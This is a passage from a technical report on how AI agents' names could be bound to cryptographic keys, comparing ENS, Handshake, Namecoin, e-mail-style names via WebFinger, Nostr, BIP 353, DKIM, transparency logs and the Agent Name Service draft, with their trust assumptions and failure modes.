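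It can also be hard to track who has which powers. Before the DAO existed, a group of keyholders ran ENS through a shared wallet. In nick.eth's *Revoke root controller role from legacy ENS multisig*, a proposal the DAO passed, an ENS contributor reported that this wallet had been left with a role on the root by mistake. That role would have let a majority of the old keyholders create or replace any ending except .eth.

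Another proposal by the same contributor, nick.eth's *Enable Root and Registrar Security Controllers*, addressed the opposite problem, that the DAO could be too slow to respond when an attacker finds a flaw. A DAO vote takes at least nine days. The DAO agreed to let a small security council immediately disable a faulty registration contract, or a whole ending without a lock. That makes ENS safer against attackers, but it also gives a few people a power they could be pressured into using.

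The rules may soon change again. EconoTimes' *ENS DAO Weighs .eth Upgrade That Would Halt New Registrations* (2026) reported that the DAO was voting until 25 October on ENSv2, a new set of contracts. Owners could keep using and renewing their existing names. The ENSv2 version of ENS's *ETH Registrar* cuts the late-renewal period from 90 days to 28, raises the price of longer names to $8 a year, and lets the contract's owner replace the part that sets prices. ENS Labs, the company that develops ENS, plans to hand its remaining administrative roles to the DAO after launch. Until then, users would depend on the company as well as the DAO.

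### How Handshake differs

Handshake, a separate blockchain that launched in 2020, allocates top-level names. Acme could own the ending "acme" and create names such as travel.acme beneath it. Handshake sells each name in an auction with hidden bids. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and the system destroys the payment. Owners have to renew every two years. At launch, Handshake's designers reserved existing top-level domains and the names of about 100,000 popular websites. Owners of the matching domains could claim these names by proving their control with signed DNS records. This gave known companies a better chance than first-come, first-served registration would have, but it made the right to a reserved name depend on the DNS.

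### What a lookup depends on

In all of these systems, a traveller who looks up Acme's agent relies on several things besides the ledger's arithmetic.

| What the traveller relies on | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| The chain's consensus | Whoever controls most of the network can block or reverse changes to records |
| The governance of the contracts | Voters or a council can change prices, renewal rules or whole endings |
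| The gateway that answers the lookup | The traveller gets a false key while the chain still holds the right one |
| The wallet's display | The screen shows a name that does not belong to the key |
| The owner's custody of the private key | A thief redirects the name, or nobody can correct it |

Consensus has been a practical worry for Namecoin. Bitcoin miners can work on both chains at once at no extra cost, and by Namecoin's figures about 71% of Bitcoin's computing power was also supporting Namecoin on 31 August 2017. According to the same comparison, China has influence over pools with a majority of the computing power on both chains. A single government can therefore have power over a ledger even when many companies share control of it. The developers of Blockstack, an identity service, ran their first version on Namecoin for a year and became worried about Namecoin's security and reliability.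 *Blockstack* (2018), a summary of their work, reports their view that such services need to be on the largest blockchain.

Most travellers would never notice an attack on consensus, because they would never read the chain themselves. Wallets and browsers usually send the question to a company's server, known as a gateway, which reads the chain for them. If that company turned dishonest, or an attacker broke into its server, a lookup could go like this:

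1. The wallet asks the gateway for the address recorded under acme.eth.
2. The gateway returns an impostor's address.
3. The wallet sends a challenge, and the impostor signs it with the private key for that address.
4. The signature passes, and the wallet tells the traveller that this is acme.eth.

Although every record on the chain is correct, the traveller has still trusted a single company, and the ledger was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

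Software can avoid the gateway by keeping its own copy of the chain, which took up about 5 gigabytes for Namecoin in 2017. A lighter program can download only a summary of each block, at most about 10 kilobytes every ten minutes, and ask for a proof with each answer. Kalodner and colleagues describe two easier but less secure options, which are to use a public DNS server that also answers for .bit (Namecoin's ending for websites) or a proxy website that fetches the page. Namecoin's developers advise against asking internet providers to answer these lookups. A provider could return false keys or hide names in ways that are hard to detect, and users would get the weaknesses of both Namecoin and the DNS.

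A record can also send the software off the chain. Of the 9,354 .bit names that Kalodner and colleagues found with usable settings, 3,348 pointed to an outside name server, which could return any answer. Some ENS lookups also leave the chain. *Enable L2 Reverse Registrars and new .eth registrar controller*, another forum discussion, traces one from a contract on Ethereum through an outside gateway to a second blockchain. A contract that requires a cryptographic proof from the second blockchain can reject a false answer from the gateway, but one that requires only the gateway's signature has to accept any answer the gateway signs.

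Wallets also translate addresses back into names, using a reverse record set by the owner of the address. The owner can enter acme.eth in this record without owning that name. A careful wallet also looks up acme.eth and checks that it leads back to the same address. Without this check, the wallet would display an impostor's address as acme.eth. The check doesn't catch look-alike names, because they do belong to the key the wallet finds.

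If Acme loses the key that controls its name in Namecoin, the name expires within about 250 days, and Acme can try to register it again before anyone else does. In ENS, anyone can keep paying the renewal fees, so the old record could remain for years with nobody able to change it. That would be harmless if the record were still correct, but it would be dangerous if a thief had since copied the agent's key.

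### How people have used the names

Kalodner and colleagues examined all 196,023 names active in Namecoin at the time to estimate how many belonged to squatters, who register names they have no use for in the hope of selling them. Owners can spread their names over many addresses, so the researchers looked for repeated values in the records rather than repeated addresses. Squatters tended to put the same contact details in every record. The names had only 34,361 different values. The researchers counted any value that appeared at least ten times as a squatter's and concluded that squatters held at least 76% of .bit names.

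They then tried to visit the websites behind the 119,624 .bit names, removing those without useful content at each stage.

| Stage | Names left |
|---|---|
| All .bit names | 119,624 |
| Settings that could lead to a server | 9,354 |
| Server responded | 5,374 |
| Not owned by one of three large squatters | 745 |
| Not a duplicate of another site | 455 |
| Not an error message or default page | 278 |
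| At least 15 words and images | 222 |
| Not also available at an ordinary domain | 28 |

The count of 28 is too strict for this report's purpose. It excludes 194 working names because their sites also had ordinary domains, an arrangement that a company like Acme would probably want for its agent. The researchers also missed sites that used only encrypted connections. Adding the 194 names back gives 222, which is still fewer than one in 500 of the registered names.

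Names for people did better than domain names. OneName, a service that stored profiles in Namecoin, had roughly 20,000 entries that looked genuine, compared with about 1,000 .bit domains. Users could link their OneName name to an existing account by posting a message from that account, and others typically found them through these links or by searching for their real names. The readable name itself therefore did little to identify them. Kalodner and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether people were using these identities for anything.

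Squatters seem to have passed few names on to people who wanted them. The researchers found 14 transactions that exchanged a name for payment in a single step, and they estimated that squatters had made at most about 250 transfers to ordinary users by any method in Namecoin's history. They blamed the low numbers partly on low fees, which made holding names cheap, and partly on the lack of a marketplace where buyers could search for names on offer.

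In a comment to ICANN, which coordinates the DNS, Urbelis (2026) of ENS Labs reported about 1.6 million active ENS registrations. That is eight times the number in the Namecoin study, but it doesn't measure how many of those names people look up.

People began squatting on ENS names early too. *Ethereum Name Service* (2021), a measurement of the system up to April 2021, searched for .eth names that matched well-known brands. The ten addresses with the most matches held 2,956 between them. One held 933, including ilovepdf.eth, and others held naver.eth, slideshare.eth and wiktionary.eth. All ten had registered their first match by early September 2017, within months of ENS's launch. A match is not always squatting, since "pearson" is a surname as well as a publisher and "allegro" is a musical term as well as a shopping site, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for one address to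 hold hundreds of matches.

Lapsed names can also mislead people. ENS keeps registrations and records in separate contracts, so a record can remain after its registration expires. Software that ignores the expiry date may keep sending people to the former owner's address. After someone else buys the name, people who remember it may reach the new owner without realising it.

Resale creates the same confusion, and is easier in ENS because each .eth name is a token in a standard format that general marketplaces can trade. An operator could build up a good reputation under a name and then sell it to somebody who wants to exploit that reputation. The Namecoin developers argue that companies need transfers to replace staff or to move a name away from a key that may have leaked. A system that doesn't check legal identity can't distinguish such a transfer from a sale. The change is visible on the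 chain, but a customer would have to look for it.

### When someone else already holds the name

Suppose Acme, now a well-known company, discovers that a stranger has held acme.eth since 2017. The name belongs to the stranger, who claimed it first. Acme can offer to buy it at whatever price the stranger asks, or wait for the registration to expire, but the stranger can keep renewing it for $160 a year. If Acme could identify the stranger, a court could order them to transfer the name, but the court could not make the contract transfer it.

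Higher prices would discourage people from hoarding thousands of names, but they would not reliably give a name to the person or organization that users expect to find behind it. Kalodner and colleagues point out that in an auction for bankofamerica.com, a criminal planning to deceive the bank's customers might outbid the bank. Handshake's auctions have the same problem, except for names that its designers reserved.

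An AI developer would run into this problem with every product. It could cheaply register the name before announcing the product, and the hidden commitment would keep anyone watching from stealing the name during registration. But product names are often ordinary words, and a squatter may have held the one the developer wants for years. If the developer then picks a variant such as acme-agent.eth, customers have to learn which variant is the real one, and other people can register the others.

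Kalodner and colleagues trace such problems to the ledger mapping names to values, when people want to find the right value for a company or person they have in mind. Making that match takes human judgement, and the researchers knew of no decentralised design that even attempted it.

Acme could supply the missing link by publishing its .eth name on its own website, as OneName's users did with their social media accounts. It could also import its existing domain into ENS instead of registering a .eth name. Customers would then recognise the name, but its ownership would again depend on the DNS, and also on the ENS DAO, which keeps ultimate control over every ending that has no lock. Ownership of acme.eth would depend only on the DAO, whose powers over it are limited.

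### Recovery and protection from seizure

In the DNS, Acme could take a dispute over acme.example to arbitration. Even a group without a registered trademark can succeed this way. CircleID's *Can an Open-Source Project Have Unregistered Trademark Rights?* describes a World Intellectual Property Organization decision about LIBBITCOIN, a free software project. The decision illustrates how community recognition can establish trademark rights, and how a new maintainer can use a documented history of stewardship to bring a case. A volunteer project that releases AI agents could make a similar argument for a domain, but no arbitrator would hear that argument for a .eth name.

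Defenders of ledgers reply that any body that can return a name to Acme can also take it away. Kalodner and colleagues cite the shutdown of wikileaks.org and the US government's domain seizures of 2011. In 2026 Verisign, which runs the .name ending, planned to cancel about 22,000 registrations because of declining use, and ICANN approved. Domain Brief's *Was eine Registrierung wert ist, wenn die Registry aufhört* reports that Patrik Fältström, a former chair of ICANN's security committee who had held one of these names since 2001, objected. The plan would have made the family-name part of these addresses available for registration, and whoever registered it next could have received the previous holder's mail.

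Verisign backed down on 5 November after formal requests for review and many letters of support. According to Domain Brief's *Verisign will bestehende .name-Registrierungen auf der dritten Ebene doch weiter betreuen*, it will maintain existing registrations as long as at least one accredited seller offers them. The owners kept their names because they could complain to an institution, though they would not have needed to if Verisign had lacked the power to cancel. The lock on .eth removes that power, but a gateway or wallet company can still refuse to show a name, which for most users would have much the same effect as cancellation.

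Resistance to seizure also protects people almost everyone would want to stop. CircleID (2014) described malware that used .bit names to communicate. A fraudster running agents under acme.eth would have the same protection, and Acme's customers would have to rely on wallet makers and gateways, each with its own rules, to block the name.

This looks like a bad trade for an established company. Acme is unlikely to lose its domain to a government, but quite likely to find that a stranger holds its .eth name and can't be removed. The balance is different for a small operator that expects trouble from a state or a registry and whose users already know its name. Such an operator can get by with almost any name. Kalodner and colleagues note that WikiLeaks, for example, might accept anything containing "wikileaks". No opponent could afford to buy every variant in advance, but neither could WikiLeaks,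 so an impostor would always find one free.

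## How would an e-mail-style name lead to an agent's key?

On a ledger, anyone can claim an unclaimed name, so customers have to learn which name is Acme's. But only Acme can create an e-mail-style name that ends in @acme.example. People also know how to share such names. Metzger (2013), in *human readable IDs*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, wanted a system in which you could "give someone your email address on a napkin in a bar" without adding a string of random characters. Metzger also wanted people to be able to replace their keys, because computers are sometimes compromised. A name that contains no part of the key meets both goals, but someone has to publish which key belongs to the name. For e-mail-style names, whoever controls the domain does this.

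### A provider and the names it assigns

The part after the @ is a domain name, which identifies a provider. The part before the @ is a label that the provider assigns. Acme can be its own provider, in which case the domain identifies the operator. It can also rent a name such as acme-travel@agents.example from a company that hosts agents for many customers. The domain then identifies only the hosting company, and "acme" is a word that some customer chose.

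Such names are decentralised like e-mail. Anyone who registers a domain can become a provider, and no provider can change another's names. But one authority makes all the decisions within each domain, and every domain is subject to the DNS hierarchy, so the names are not distributed in Wilcox-O'Hearn's sense. An operator can leave a provider it distrusts, but can keep the name only if it owns the domain.

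In *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft submitted to the IETF, Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026) propose much the same division of authority. Each provider would run its own part of the DNS, add and remove agents there, and take responsibility for their actions. Duda and colleagues don't expect agents to last long enough to earn reputations, so people would decide whether to trust the provider.

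In *Agent Naming Convention*, Kaminski (2026) compared six formats for naming agents and rated the e-mail style the most familiar and the easiest to say aloud, but chose another format, partly because freya@peterkaminski.github looks like an e-mail address. Acme's travel@acme.example could cause confusion if messages sent there reach human staff while the key published under that name belongs to an agent.

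### From the typed name to a checked signature

WebFinger, a general protocol for looking up names of this form, can show how the software would find the key. Jones, Salgueiro and colleagues (2013), in *WebFinger*, specify a fixed path on each domain where software can ask about an account. They leave it to each application to define what the answer contains, so providers and verifiers would first have to agree on an entry for agents' keys. A traveller's software could then go through these steps:

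1. It splits travel@acme.example at the @.
2. It asks a DNS server for the network address of acme.example. That server gets the answer from the DNS root, the registry for .example and the company that hosts Acme's DNS records.
3. It connects to that address over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's protocol. Acme's web server presents a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that the server's key belongs to acme.example.
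4. It requests the path /.well-known/webfinger and gives acct:travel@acme.example as the account it wants. The prefix "acct:" marks the string as an account and not a mailbox.
5. The web server returns a record that contains the agent's public key or a link to it.
6. The software sends the agent a fresh challenge and checks the signed reply against that key.

Several parties could make this end with an impostor's key.

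| Who could lie | How | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The DNS server that the software asks | It returns the address of an impostor's web server | The impostor also needs a certificate for acme.example |
| The registry, the registrar that sold the domain, or the DNS host | It points the whole domain at the impostor | Very little, since the impostor can then obtain a valid certificate |
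| A certificate authority | It issues a certificate to the impostor | The impostor also has to divert the traveller's connection |
| Whoever runs the web server | They return a false key for "travel" | Nothing in the protocol |
| A thief with the agent's private key | The thief signs the challenge | Acme has to notice and publish a new key |

The fourth row may cover more than one company, because Jones and colleagues let a domain's owner redirect lookups to a hosting service, much as a company can have another firm handle its mail. They require the software to stop the lookup if the certificate is invalid, and never to retry over an unencrypted connection. They also acknowledge that HTTPS cannot protect against a malicious server administrator.

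### How earlier systems find a key or a payment address

Social networks and payment systems have used similar names for years. The names look alike, but they make people rely on different parties.

| System | Example | Where software looks | What it finds | Whom people rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFinger on the Fediverse | alyssa@social.example | A fixed path on the domain | A social media account | The web server and certificate authorities |
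| Nostr's NIP-05 | bob@example.com | A file on the domain | A public key | The web server and certificate authorities |
| Lightning address | satoshi@example.com | A fixed path on the domain | A new invoice for each payment | The web server, which must be online, and certificate authorities |
| BIP 353 | ₿matt@mattcorallo.com | A signed DNS record | Payment instructions | The domain's owner and the DNS hierarchy |
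| Stellar | name*yourdomain.com | A server listed in a file on the domain | An account's public key | Both servers and certificate authorities |
| FIO | vitalik@safu | A ledger | Payment addresses | The ledger and, for new names, the domain's owner |

The Fediverse is a set of independently run social media servers. Their software uses WebFinger to find an account from its name. SWICG, a group that documents this method, also describes how to find the name from the account.

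Nostr is a social network in which each account is a key pair, so it comes closest to what agents need. A profile can include a name such as bob@example.com. *Mapping Nostr keys to DNS-based internet identifiers* describes how the reader's software checks that name. The software downloads a file from example.com and shows the name only if the file lists the profile's key next to "bob". Anyone can create a profile with a copied name and picture, as the payments company Block warns in a post about impersonation of its account, but an impostor can't add a key to the file on Block's domain.

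The check is much less useful on a domain that gives names to anybody. Semisol, Quentin and colleagues, who run several such services, asked app makers to stop showing a checkmark beside these names. They compared the names to e-mail addresses, where a "jack" at Cash App's domain is presumably the Jack who works there, but a "jack" at a public mail provider could be any Jack. A checkmark beside acme-travel@agents.example would mislead travellers in the same way.

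Lightning is a payment network built on Bitcoin. To pay a Lightning address, a sender's wallet contacts the web server at the address's domain, asks for an invoice for the chosen amount, and pays it. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *Lightning address*, somebody who hijacks the domain's DNS records or certificate can replace the server's answer without tampering with the recipient's Lightning software. The payer would then receive the attacker's invoice under the recipient's name.

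*DNS Payment Instructions* (Corallo and Teinturier, 2024), a newer Bitcoin specification also called BIP 353, puts the payment details in the DNS itself, so the lookup doesn't need a web server. For Acme's agent, the record would be at travel.user._bitcoin-payment.acme.example. The wallet must itself check the signatures on the record, all the way up to the DNS root, and must reject the name if it finds two competing payment records. Wallets show ₿ before a checked name to distinguish it from an e-mail address. They must not look up a name if they already have a usable address or key.

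Spiral's *Making Bitcoin Speak Human*, which promotes this format, claims that nobody can spoof the payment instructions. That is true of outsiders who tamper with the answer on its way, but anyone who controls the domain's signing key could still spoof them. A wallet can also hand the whole chain of signatures to an offline device to check. An agent could presumably attach a similar chain to its first message, so that a hotel could verify the key without contacting Acme's server.

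Stellar, a payment network, returns the public key directly. Stellar's *module Federation.Server* describes software that splits the name and reads a file on the domain to find the server that handles lookups for its users. Brockman's *Setting up federated addresses with Stellar* shows an early version, in which the name gdb@stripe.com led to a Stellar address through a server at stripe.com. Users could not tell from the name whether it was for e-mail or payments. The current format uses an asterisk instead of the @.

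FIO keeps the two-part form but stores names on a ledger, and its domains, such as "safu", are not DNS domains. By default, only a domain's owner can register names under it, but the owner can open it to everybody. Whoever holds the private key for a registered name controls that name and can transfer it. The domain's owner therefore seems to have less power over existing names than an e-mail provider does, but people have to rely on the ledger and the software that reads it.

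### What e-mail signatures prove

Mail servers have long signed messages using a system called DKIM, in which the signing domain publishes its public key in the DNS. The sending server signs the message body and selected header lines, then adds the signature and the domain's name to the message. The receiving server fetches the public key and checks the signature. Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, describes a valid signature as a claim by the domain's owner to "some responsibility" for the message, and treats the signer's identity as separate from the author's.

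A valid signature also doesn't make a message's content true. Hansen explains in *DomainKeys Identified Mail* that it shows only that the signed parts arrived unchanged, even when the signing domain matches the one in the sender's address.

A second system, DMARC, connects these checks to the sender's address that people see. It compares the domain in that address with a domain that has passed DKIM or a related check. In the version published in May 2026, a domain's owner can state how receivers should handle messages that fail and can request reports on the domain's use (Herr and Levine, 2026, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*). Receivers still make the final decision.

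Suppose a hotel receives a booking from travel@acme.example that passes both checks. The hotel can conclude that Acme's domain authorised the message, but an employee, the booking agent or an intruder with the mailbox password could have written it. Acme's mail server normally signs all the company's mail with the same key, so the signature does not show which of them did.

If "travel" had its own key, the hotel could tell the holder of that key from the holder of the "billing" key. A valid signature still wouldn't show that a program had used the key, because an Acme employee with access to it could sign a message manually.

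### Reassigned names, false answers and lapsed domains

A provider can give a name to somebody else at any time. Lightning Address nevertheless promotes its names to developers of AI agents as permanent, promising that "agent@company.ai always works". Breez's *LNURL-Pay and BIP353 registration*, a guide for developers of payment apps, says that when a user changes their username, anyone else can register the old one. If Acme gave up a rented name in this way, customers who remembered it could pay a stranger by mistake.

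Nostr limits the damage by requiring software to follow the key. When a user follows bob@bob.com, the software must save Bob's key. If bob.com later lists a different key under "bob", the software must keep the old one and stop showing the name. As with petnames, this protects people who have saved a key until its owner has to replace it. Acme can sign the new key with the old one, but if Acme has lost the old key or a thief also has it, customers need other evidence.

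The provider can also give different people different keys for the same name. Jones and colleagues permit a WebFinger server to vary its answers depending on who asks, and give the example of a company that shows employees' pictures only to people inside its network. A dishonest provider could give one hotel the wrong key and everyone else the correct one. Acme would see nothing wrong, because it would get the correct key when it looked up its own name.

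If the provider's domain lapses, its next owner controls every name under it. OpenSats' *NIP-05* points out that a Nostr user who loses the domain loses the name, but the account still works under its key. Customers who had saved the key of Acme's agent would be safe, but anyone who looked up travel@acme.example for the first time would get whatever key the new owner had published.

In 2021, names on FIO's ledger could expire, and notes from its steering committee record a concern that somebody else might register an expired name. The notes include a suggestion to keep the name but delete its contents. FIO has since advertised names that never expire, although owners still have to renew the domains.

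### What registrars, DNSSEC, certificates and disputes add

Under ICANN's rules, a registrar has to warn the owner about a month before a domain expires and again about a week before. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* also covers domains that the registrar deletes eight or more days after they expire. The registrar must stop such a domain from working normally for at least the last eight days on which the owner could renew, as far as the registry allows. This is harder to miss than a warning, because Acme's lookups would fail and its customers would probably complain in time for it to renew. But ICANN's *FAQs for Registrants* (2018) notes that fees and options for recovering an expired domain vary by registrar. A thief who breaks into Acme's account at the registrar can also redirect the domain without waiting for it to expire.

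BIP 353 relies on DNSSEC, a system of signatures for DNS records. The verifier's software starts with a public key for the DNS root. The root signs a hash of the key for .example, the .example registry signs a hash of Acme's key, and Acme's key signs the record for "travel". If an outsider changes the record in transit, the signature no longer matches. Acme has to turn DNSSEC on, which many domain owners have not done, and the verifier's software has to check the signatures itself to avoid relying on another company's DNS server to do so.

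The chain does not protect anyone from the parties that sign it. The registry, or the registrar that supplies it with the hash of Acme's key, could replace that hash. Many companies also let their DNS host hold the signing key. Whoever holds it can sign two different records for "travel" and give them to different people, and both will pass verification. Singling out one hotel is probably harder than with WebFinger, because DNS queries usually go through a shared server that hides who is asking, as Corallo and Teinturier note.

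Web software accepts certificates from many authorities, and a mistake by any one of them could affect acme.example, whereas DNSSEC depends only on the parties directly above Acme in the DNS hierarchy. An authority usually issues a basic certificate to anyone who can show control of the domain by changing a DNS record or placing a file on the website. A thief who has taken over the domain can pass that test, and so can the next owner after it lapses.

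Arbitration would help Acme in only some disputes. Under the standard ICANN procedure, a panel can order the registrar to transfer a domain if a trademark owner shows that the domain is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. This would help Acme against a stranger who registers acme-travel.example. But the procedure doesn't cover the labels in front of the @, so if a stranger rents acme-travel@agents.example, Acme would have to complain to the provider or go to court.

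The procedure also creates a risk for users. If a panel transfers a domain that hosts other people's agents, the new owner decides which keys to publish for all of them.

### How a transparency log exposes a false key

A transparency log is a public record that people can check for changes and removals. Here it would list names and the keys bound to them. A provider could still publish a false key for Acme's agent, but the log can ensure that doing so leaves evidence Acme will find.

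Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) defines as a binary tree in which each node above the bottom row is the hash of its two children joined together. Suppose the log has eight entries with the hashes *h*₁ to *h*₈, and the third entry is the binding for Acme's agent. The log hashes these values in pairs to get *h*₁₂, *h*₃₄, *h*₅₆ and *h*₇₈, hashes those in pairs to get *h*₁₂₃₄ and *h*₅₆₇₈, and hashes the last two together to get a single value called the root. The provider signs and publishes the root.

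An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For the third entry, the provider sends the hotel *h*₄, *h*₁₂ and *h*₅₆₇₈. The hotel's software hashes the binding it received to get *h*₃ and then computes, with *H* now standing for the log's hash function:

- *h*₃₄ = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)
- *h*₁₂₃₄ = *H*(*h*₁₂ ‖ *h*₃₄)
- root = *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈)

If the result equals the published root, the binding is in the log. A different key would give a different *h*₃ and so a different root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a billion entries (about 2³⁰) needs a proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes each.

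A consistency proof shows that the provider has only added entries to the log. Suppose the hotel saved the root *h*₁₂₃₄ when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight entries, the provider sends *h*₅₆₇₈, and the hotel checks that *H*(*h*₁₂₃₄ ‖ *h*₅₆₇₈) equals the new root. If the provider had altered or removed any of the first four entries, it could not find a value that passes this check. Other sizes need a few more hashes, but a proof for a billion entries has at most 31, or 992 bytes.

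Despite both proofs, a provider could keep two logs, one for the hotel and one for everybody else, each of which would pass every check on its own. The two logs can't have the same root, so the hotel can detect the deception by comparing roots with somebody who has seen the other log. Software can make this comparison through independent servers called witnesses. A witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one it signed, and the hotel's software rejects any root without enough witness signatures. The provider would then need the help of several witnesses to deceive the hotel.

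A directory of keys also has to show which key each name has now, because the old entry for "travel" stays in the log after Acme replaces the key. Designers therefore give each name one fixed place in a second tree. A hash of the name determines the path to that place, with each bit of the hash selecting the left or right branch. The provider can then prove which key a name has now, or that it has none. Auditors check that each new version of the directory follows from the last.

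With all this in place, a provider that wants to give the hotel a false key has to put it in the directory that everyone sees. Acme can find the key there, but only if somebody at Acme, or a program, looks up Acme's name. Acme may also find it too late, after the hotel has accepted a false booking. And the log would record a thief's new key in the same way as one that Acme had chosen, since only Acme knows which keys it made.

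Certificate authorities already work under this kind of scrutiny. Major browsers reject a website's certificate unless it comes with evidence that public logs have recorded it, so Acme can watch those logs for certificates it never requested. Acme could find an impostor's certificate for acme.example this way, but not a false key for "travel" on its own server.

### Key transparency in messaging apps

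WhatsApp, Signal and Apple's iMessage have all introduced key transparency. Each service runs a directory that links each account to the keys of its owner's devices. If the company added a key of its own, it could read messages meant for the owner. Users could already guard against this by comparing long codes with their contacts, but few did. Key transparency automates most of this checking. A phone can check that the directory lists only keys made by its owner's devices, and contacts' phones can check that they receive the same directory.

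The systems still depend on a small number of institutions. WhatsApp has relied on Cloudflare as its outside auditor, because checking every update to such a large directory takes a lot of computing power. Apple's version works only if both people in a conversation turn it on.

A messaging company runs the directory and writes the app, so it can make every phone perform the checks. With e-mail-style names, thousands of providers would each have a directory, and hotels and travellers would use software from many other companies. A small provider's log might have no auditor. Providers could share a few large logs, but they would have to agree on a format and on who pays for the auditing. Some designs for agents do not address this problem. Avizheh and colleagues, for example, assume that the provider may try to learn about its users but will follow the protocol.

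An agent can look up its own name every few minutes, which a person would find tedious. If the agent runs on the provider's machines, though, the provider could interfere with the check. Acme would do better to run the check on its own computer and compare the result with the list of keys it has made.

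## What do the naming schemes now being built for AI agents check?

Acme could publish its agent's key through WebFinger or a signed DNS record today, but it would first have to agree on a format with every hotel. Several groups are now writing formats specifically for agents. The Agent Name Service (ANS), DNSid and Groundmark use domain names, while ENSIP-25 uses the blockchain names of ENS. The three domain-name designs were submitted to the IETF as Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can file. A draft lapses after six months unless its authors renew it, and publication does not mean the IETF approves it.

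### Registering with the Agent Name Service

In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, the draft of April 2026, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) build an agent's name from a version number and a host name. If Acme's agent runs at travel.acme.example, the name of its first release is ans://v1.0.0.travel.acme.example. To get that name, Acme has to deal with a registration authority, a company that checks applications and arranges certificates:

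1. Acme creates a key pair for the agent. It sends the authority the public key, the host name, the version and at least one address where the agent answers.
2. The authority checks that Acme controls the domain, using the same tests as a certificate authority.
3. The authority obtains two certificates for the agent.
4. The authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to a transparency log.
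5. Acme installs the certificates and publishes DNS records that lead verifiers to the log entry.

One of the two is an ordinary web certificate for travel.acme.example, which Acme keeps when it updates the agent. The other, the identity certificate, contains the full ANS name, so Acme needs a new one for every release. Industry rules forbid public certificate authorities to put such names in certificates, so a private authority issues the identity certificate. A hotel that wants to check it has to install that authority's root certificate. The hotel then relies on an authority beyond those its browser already accepts, and the company that handled the registration may also run that authority.

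The hotel sees a different certificate depending on which agent starts the connection. When Acme's agent contacts the hotel's agent, it presents its identity certificate, which contains its version. If the hotel's agent starts the connection, it receives Acme's web certificate, which doesn't contain the version, so it has to look that up in the log. During an update, the old and new versions both stay registered and share one web certificate, so the hotel presumably cannot tell which one answered.

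### Bronze, Silver and Gold

The draft defines three levels of verification, each of which adds a check to the one before.

| Level | What the verifier's software does | Whom it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze | Checks the web certificate, as a browser would | Certificate authorities |
| Silver | Also compares the certificate's hash with a DNSSEC-signed record | The DNS hierarchy as well |
| Gold | Also checks the entry in the log | The registration authority and the log as well |

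A level describes how thoroughly a verifier has checked an agent rather than grading the agent itself, so two hotels can reach different levels with the same agent. At Bronze, the verifier establishes no more than a browser does when it opens a website.

Verification software can also drop to a lower level of checking. If the domain doesn't use DNSSEC, the verifier ignores the DNS record and relies on the certificate alone. If the log doesn't respond, the verifier continues without it and notes the downgrade. An attacker who can block the connection to the log could bring a careful verifier down from Gold to Silver, so a program that is about to send money would do better to stop if the log doesn't respond. The *ans verify* library on docs.rs finds the log entry through the DNS and compares certificate hashes, but makes the DNSSEC-signed record optional.

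### A look-alike supplier

Courtney and colleagues open with two failures that ANS is meant to address. In one, a company tells its payment agent to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has set up a look-alike address, payments-supplier.example.com, with a valid web certificate. The payment agent can't tell this address from the supplier's real one, because the usual certificate proves only that somebody controls the domain.

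The ANS registration check proves the same thing. The attacker controls the look-alike domain, so they can pass the check, collect both certificates, get a log entry and publish signed DNS records. A payment agent that made every check would reach Gold and send the money to the attacker.

The draft's remedies are optional. The supplier can buy a certificate whose issuer has also checked the organisation's identity, and can also add its Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), an international code for companies and other organisations. Either would raise its score with a "trust index", a kind of rating service that the draft leaves to a companion document. But anyone can look up a company's LEI, and the draft says little about how an authority would check that the applicant is that company. If an authority accepted the code without checking, the attacker could use the supplier's LEI.

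Even a properly checked identity helps only if the payment agent has a record of whom it should pay. If the company's records contain the supplier's correct domain, comparing the domains would expose the impostor, and an ordinary web certificate would be enough to confirm the real supplier. If they contain only the supplier's legal name, a checked company identity would be useful. If they contain neither, ANS offers some indirect help. A payment agent could refuse any name that first appeared in the log last week, and the supplier could search the log for names that resemble its own. The three levels include neither precaution.

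### An audited agent that changes

In the other opening case, a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model. Its certificate stays valid and the agent keeps answering, but the auditors never examined the software it now runs.

ANS requires a new version number and a new registration for every change to the agent's software or capabilities, even a one-line fix. When a supplier registers a move from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0, it gets a new identity certificate, and its customers can see that the audit covered the earlier release. But a supplier can hide a change by not registering it, because the registration process doesn't measure the running software. ANS provides for monitoring services, but these compare the agent's DNS records and published description with the log, and the supplier can replace the model without changing the records or the description.

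The old identity certificate therefore keeps working, and a verifier can still reach Gold. The sample registration in the draft lasts seven months. Renewing it requires a fresh check of the domain, but the supplier only has to state that the software is unchanged. Courtney and colleagues claim only that their mechanisms "prove which version was declared and when", and leave attestation of the running software to future work.

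A dated declaration still has some value, but only after someone discovers the swap. The supplier then cannot pretend to have announced it earlier, and a customer can show a court which version the supplier claimed to be running. Even an honest supplier may not know about a swap if it rents its model from another company that changes the model without notice.

### Who could forge an ANS registration

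A thief who takes over Acme's domain, acme.example, can pass the registration check. When a different party registers a host name that is already in use, the authority must permanently revoke the earlier registration. This rule protects customers after a genuine sale of the domain, but it also lets a thief who held the domain for an afternoon cancel Acme's registration, and Acme would have to register again.

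A dishonest registration authority could obtain an identity certificate that puts an impostor's key under Acme's name. A hotel that checked only this certificate would accept the impostor. Acme can publish the hash of its real identity certificate in its own DNS records, which the draft does not allow the authority to change, but this protects only a hotel that checks those records.

Courtney and colleagues say that if an attacker compromises any one part of the system, the other parts can detect it. They acknowledge that this fails if the registration authority and the log's operator work together, and that one company may run both. In that case, a single dishonest company or a single break-in could produce false entries without any independent check.

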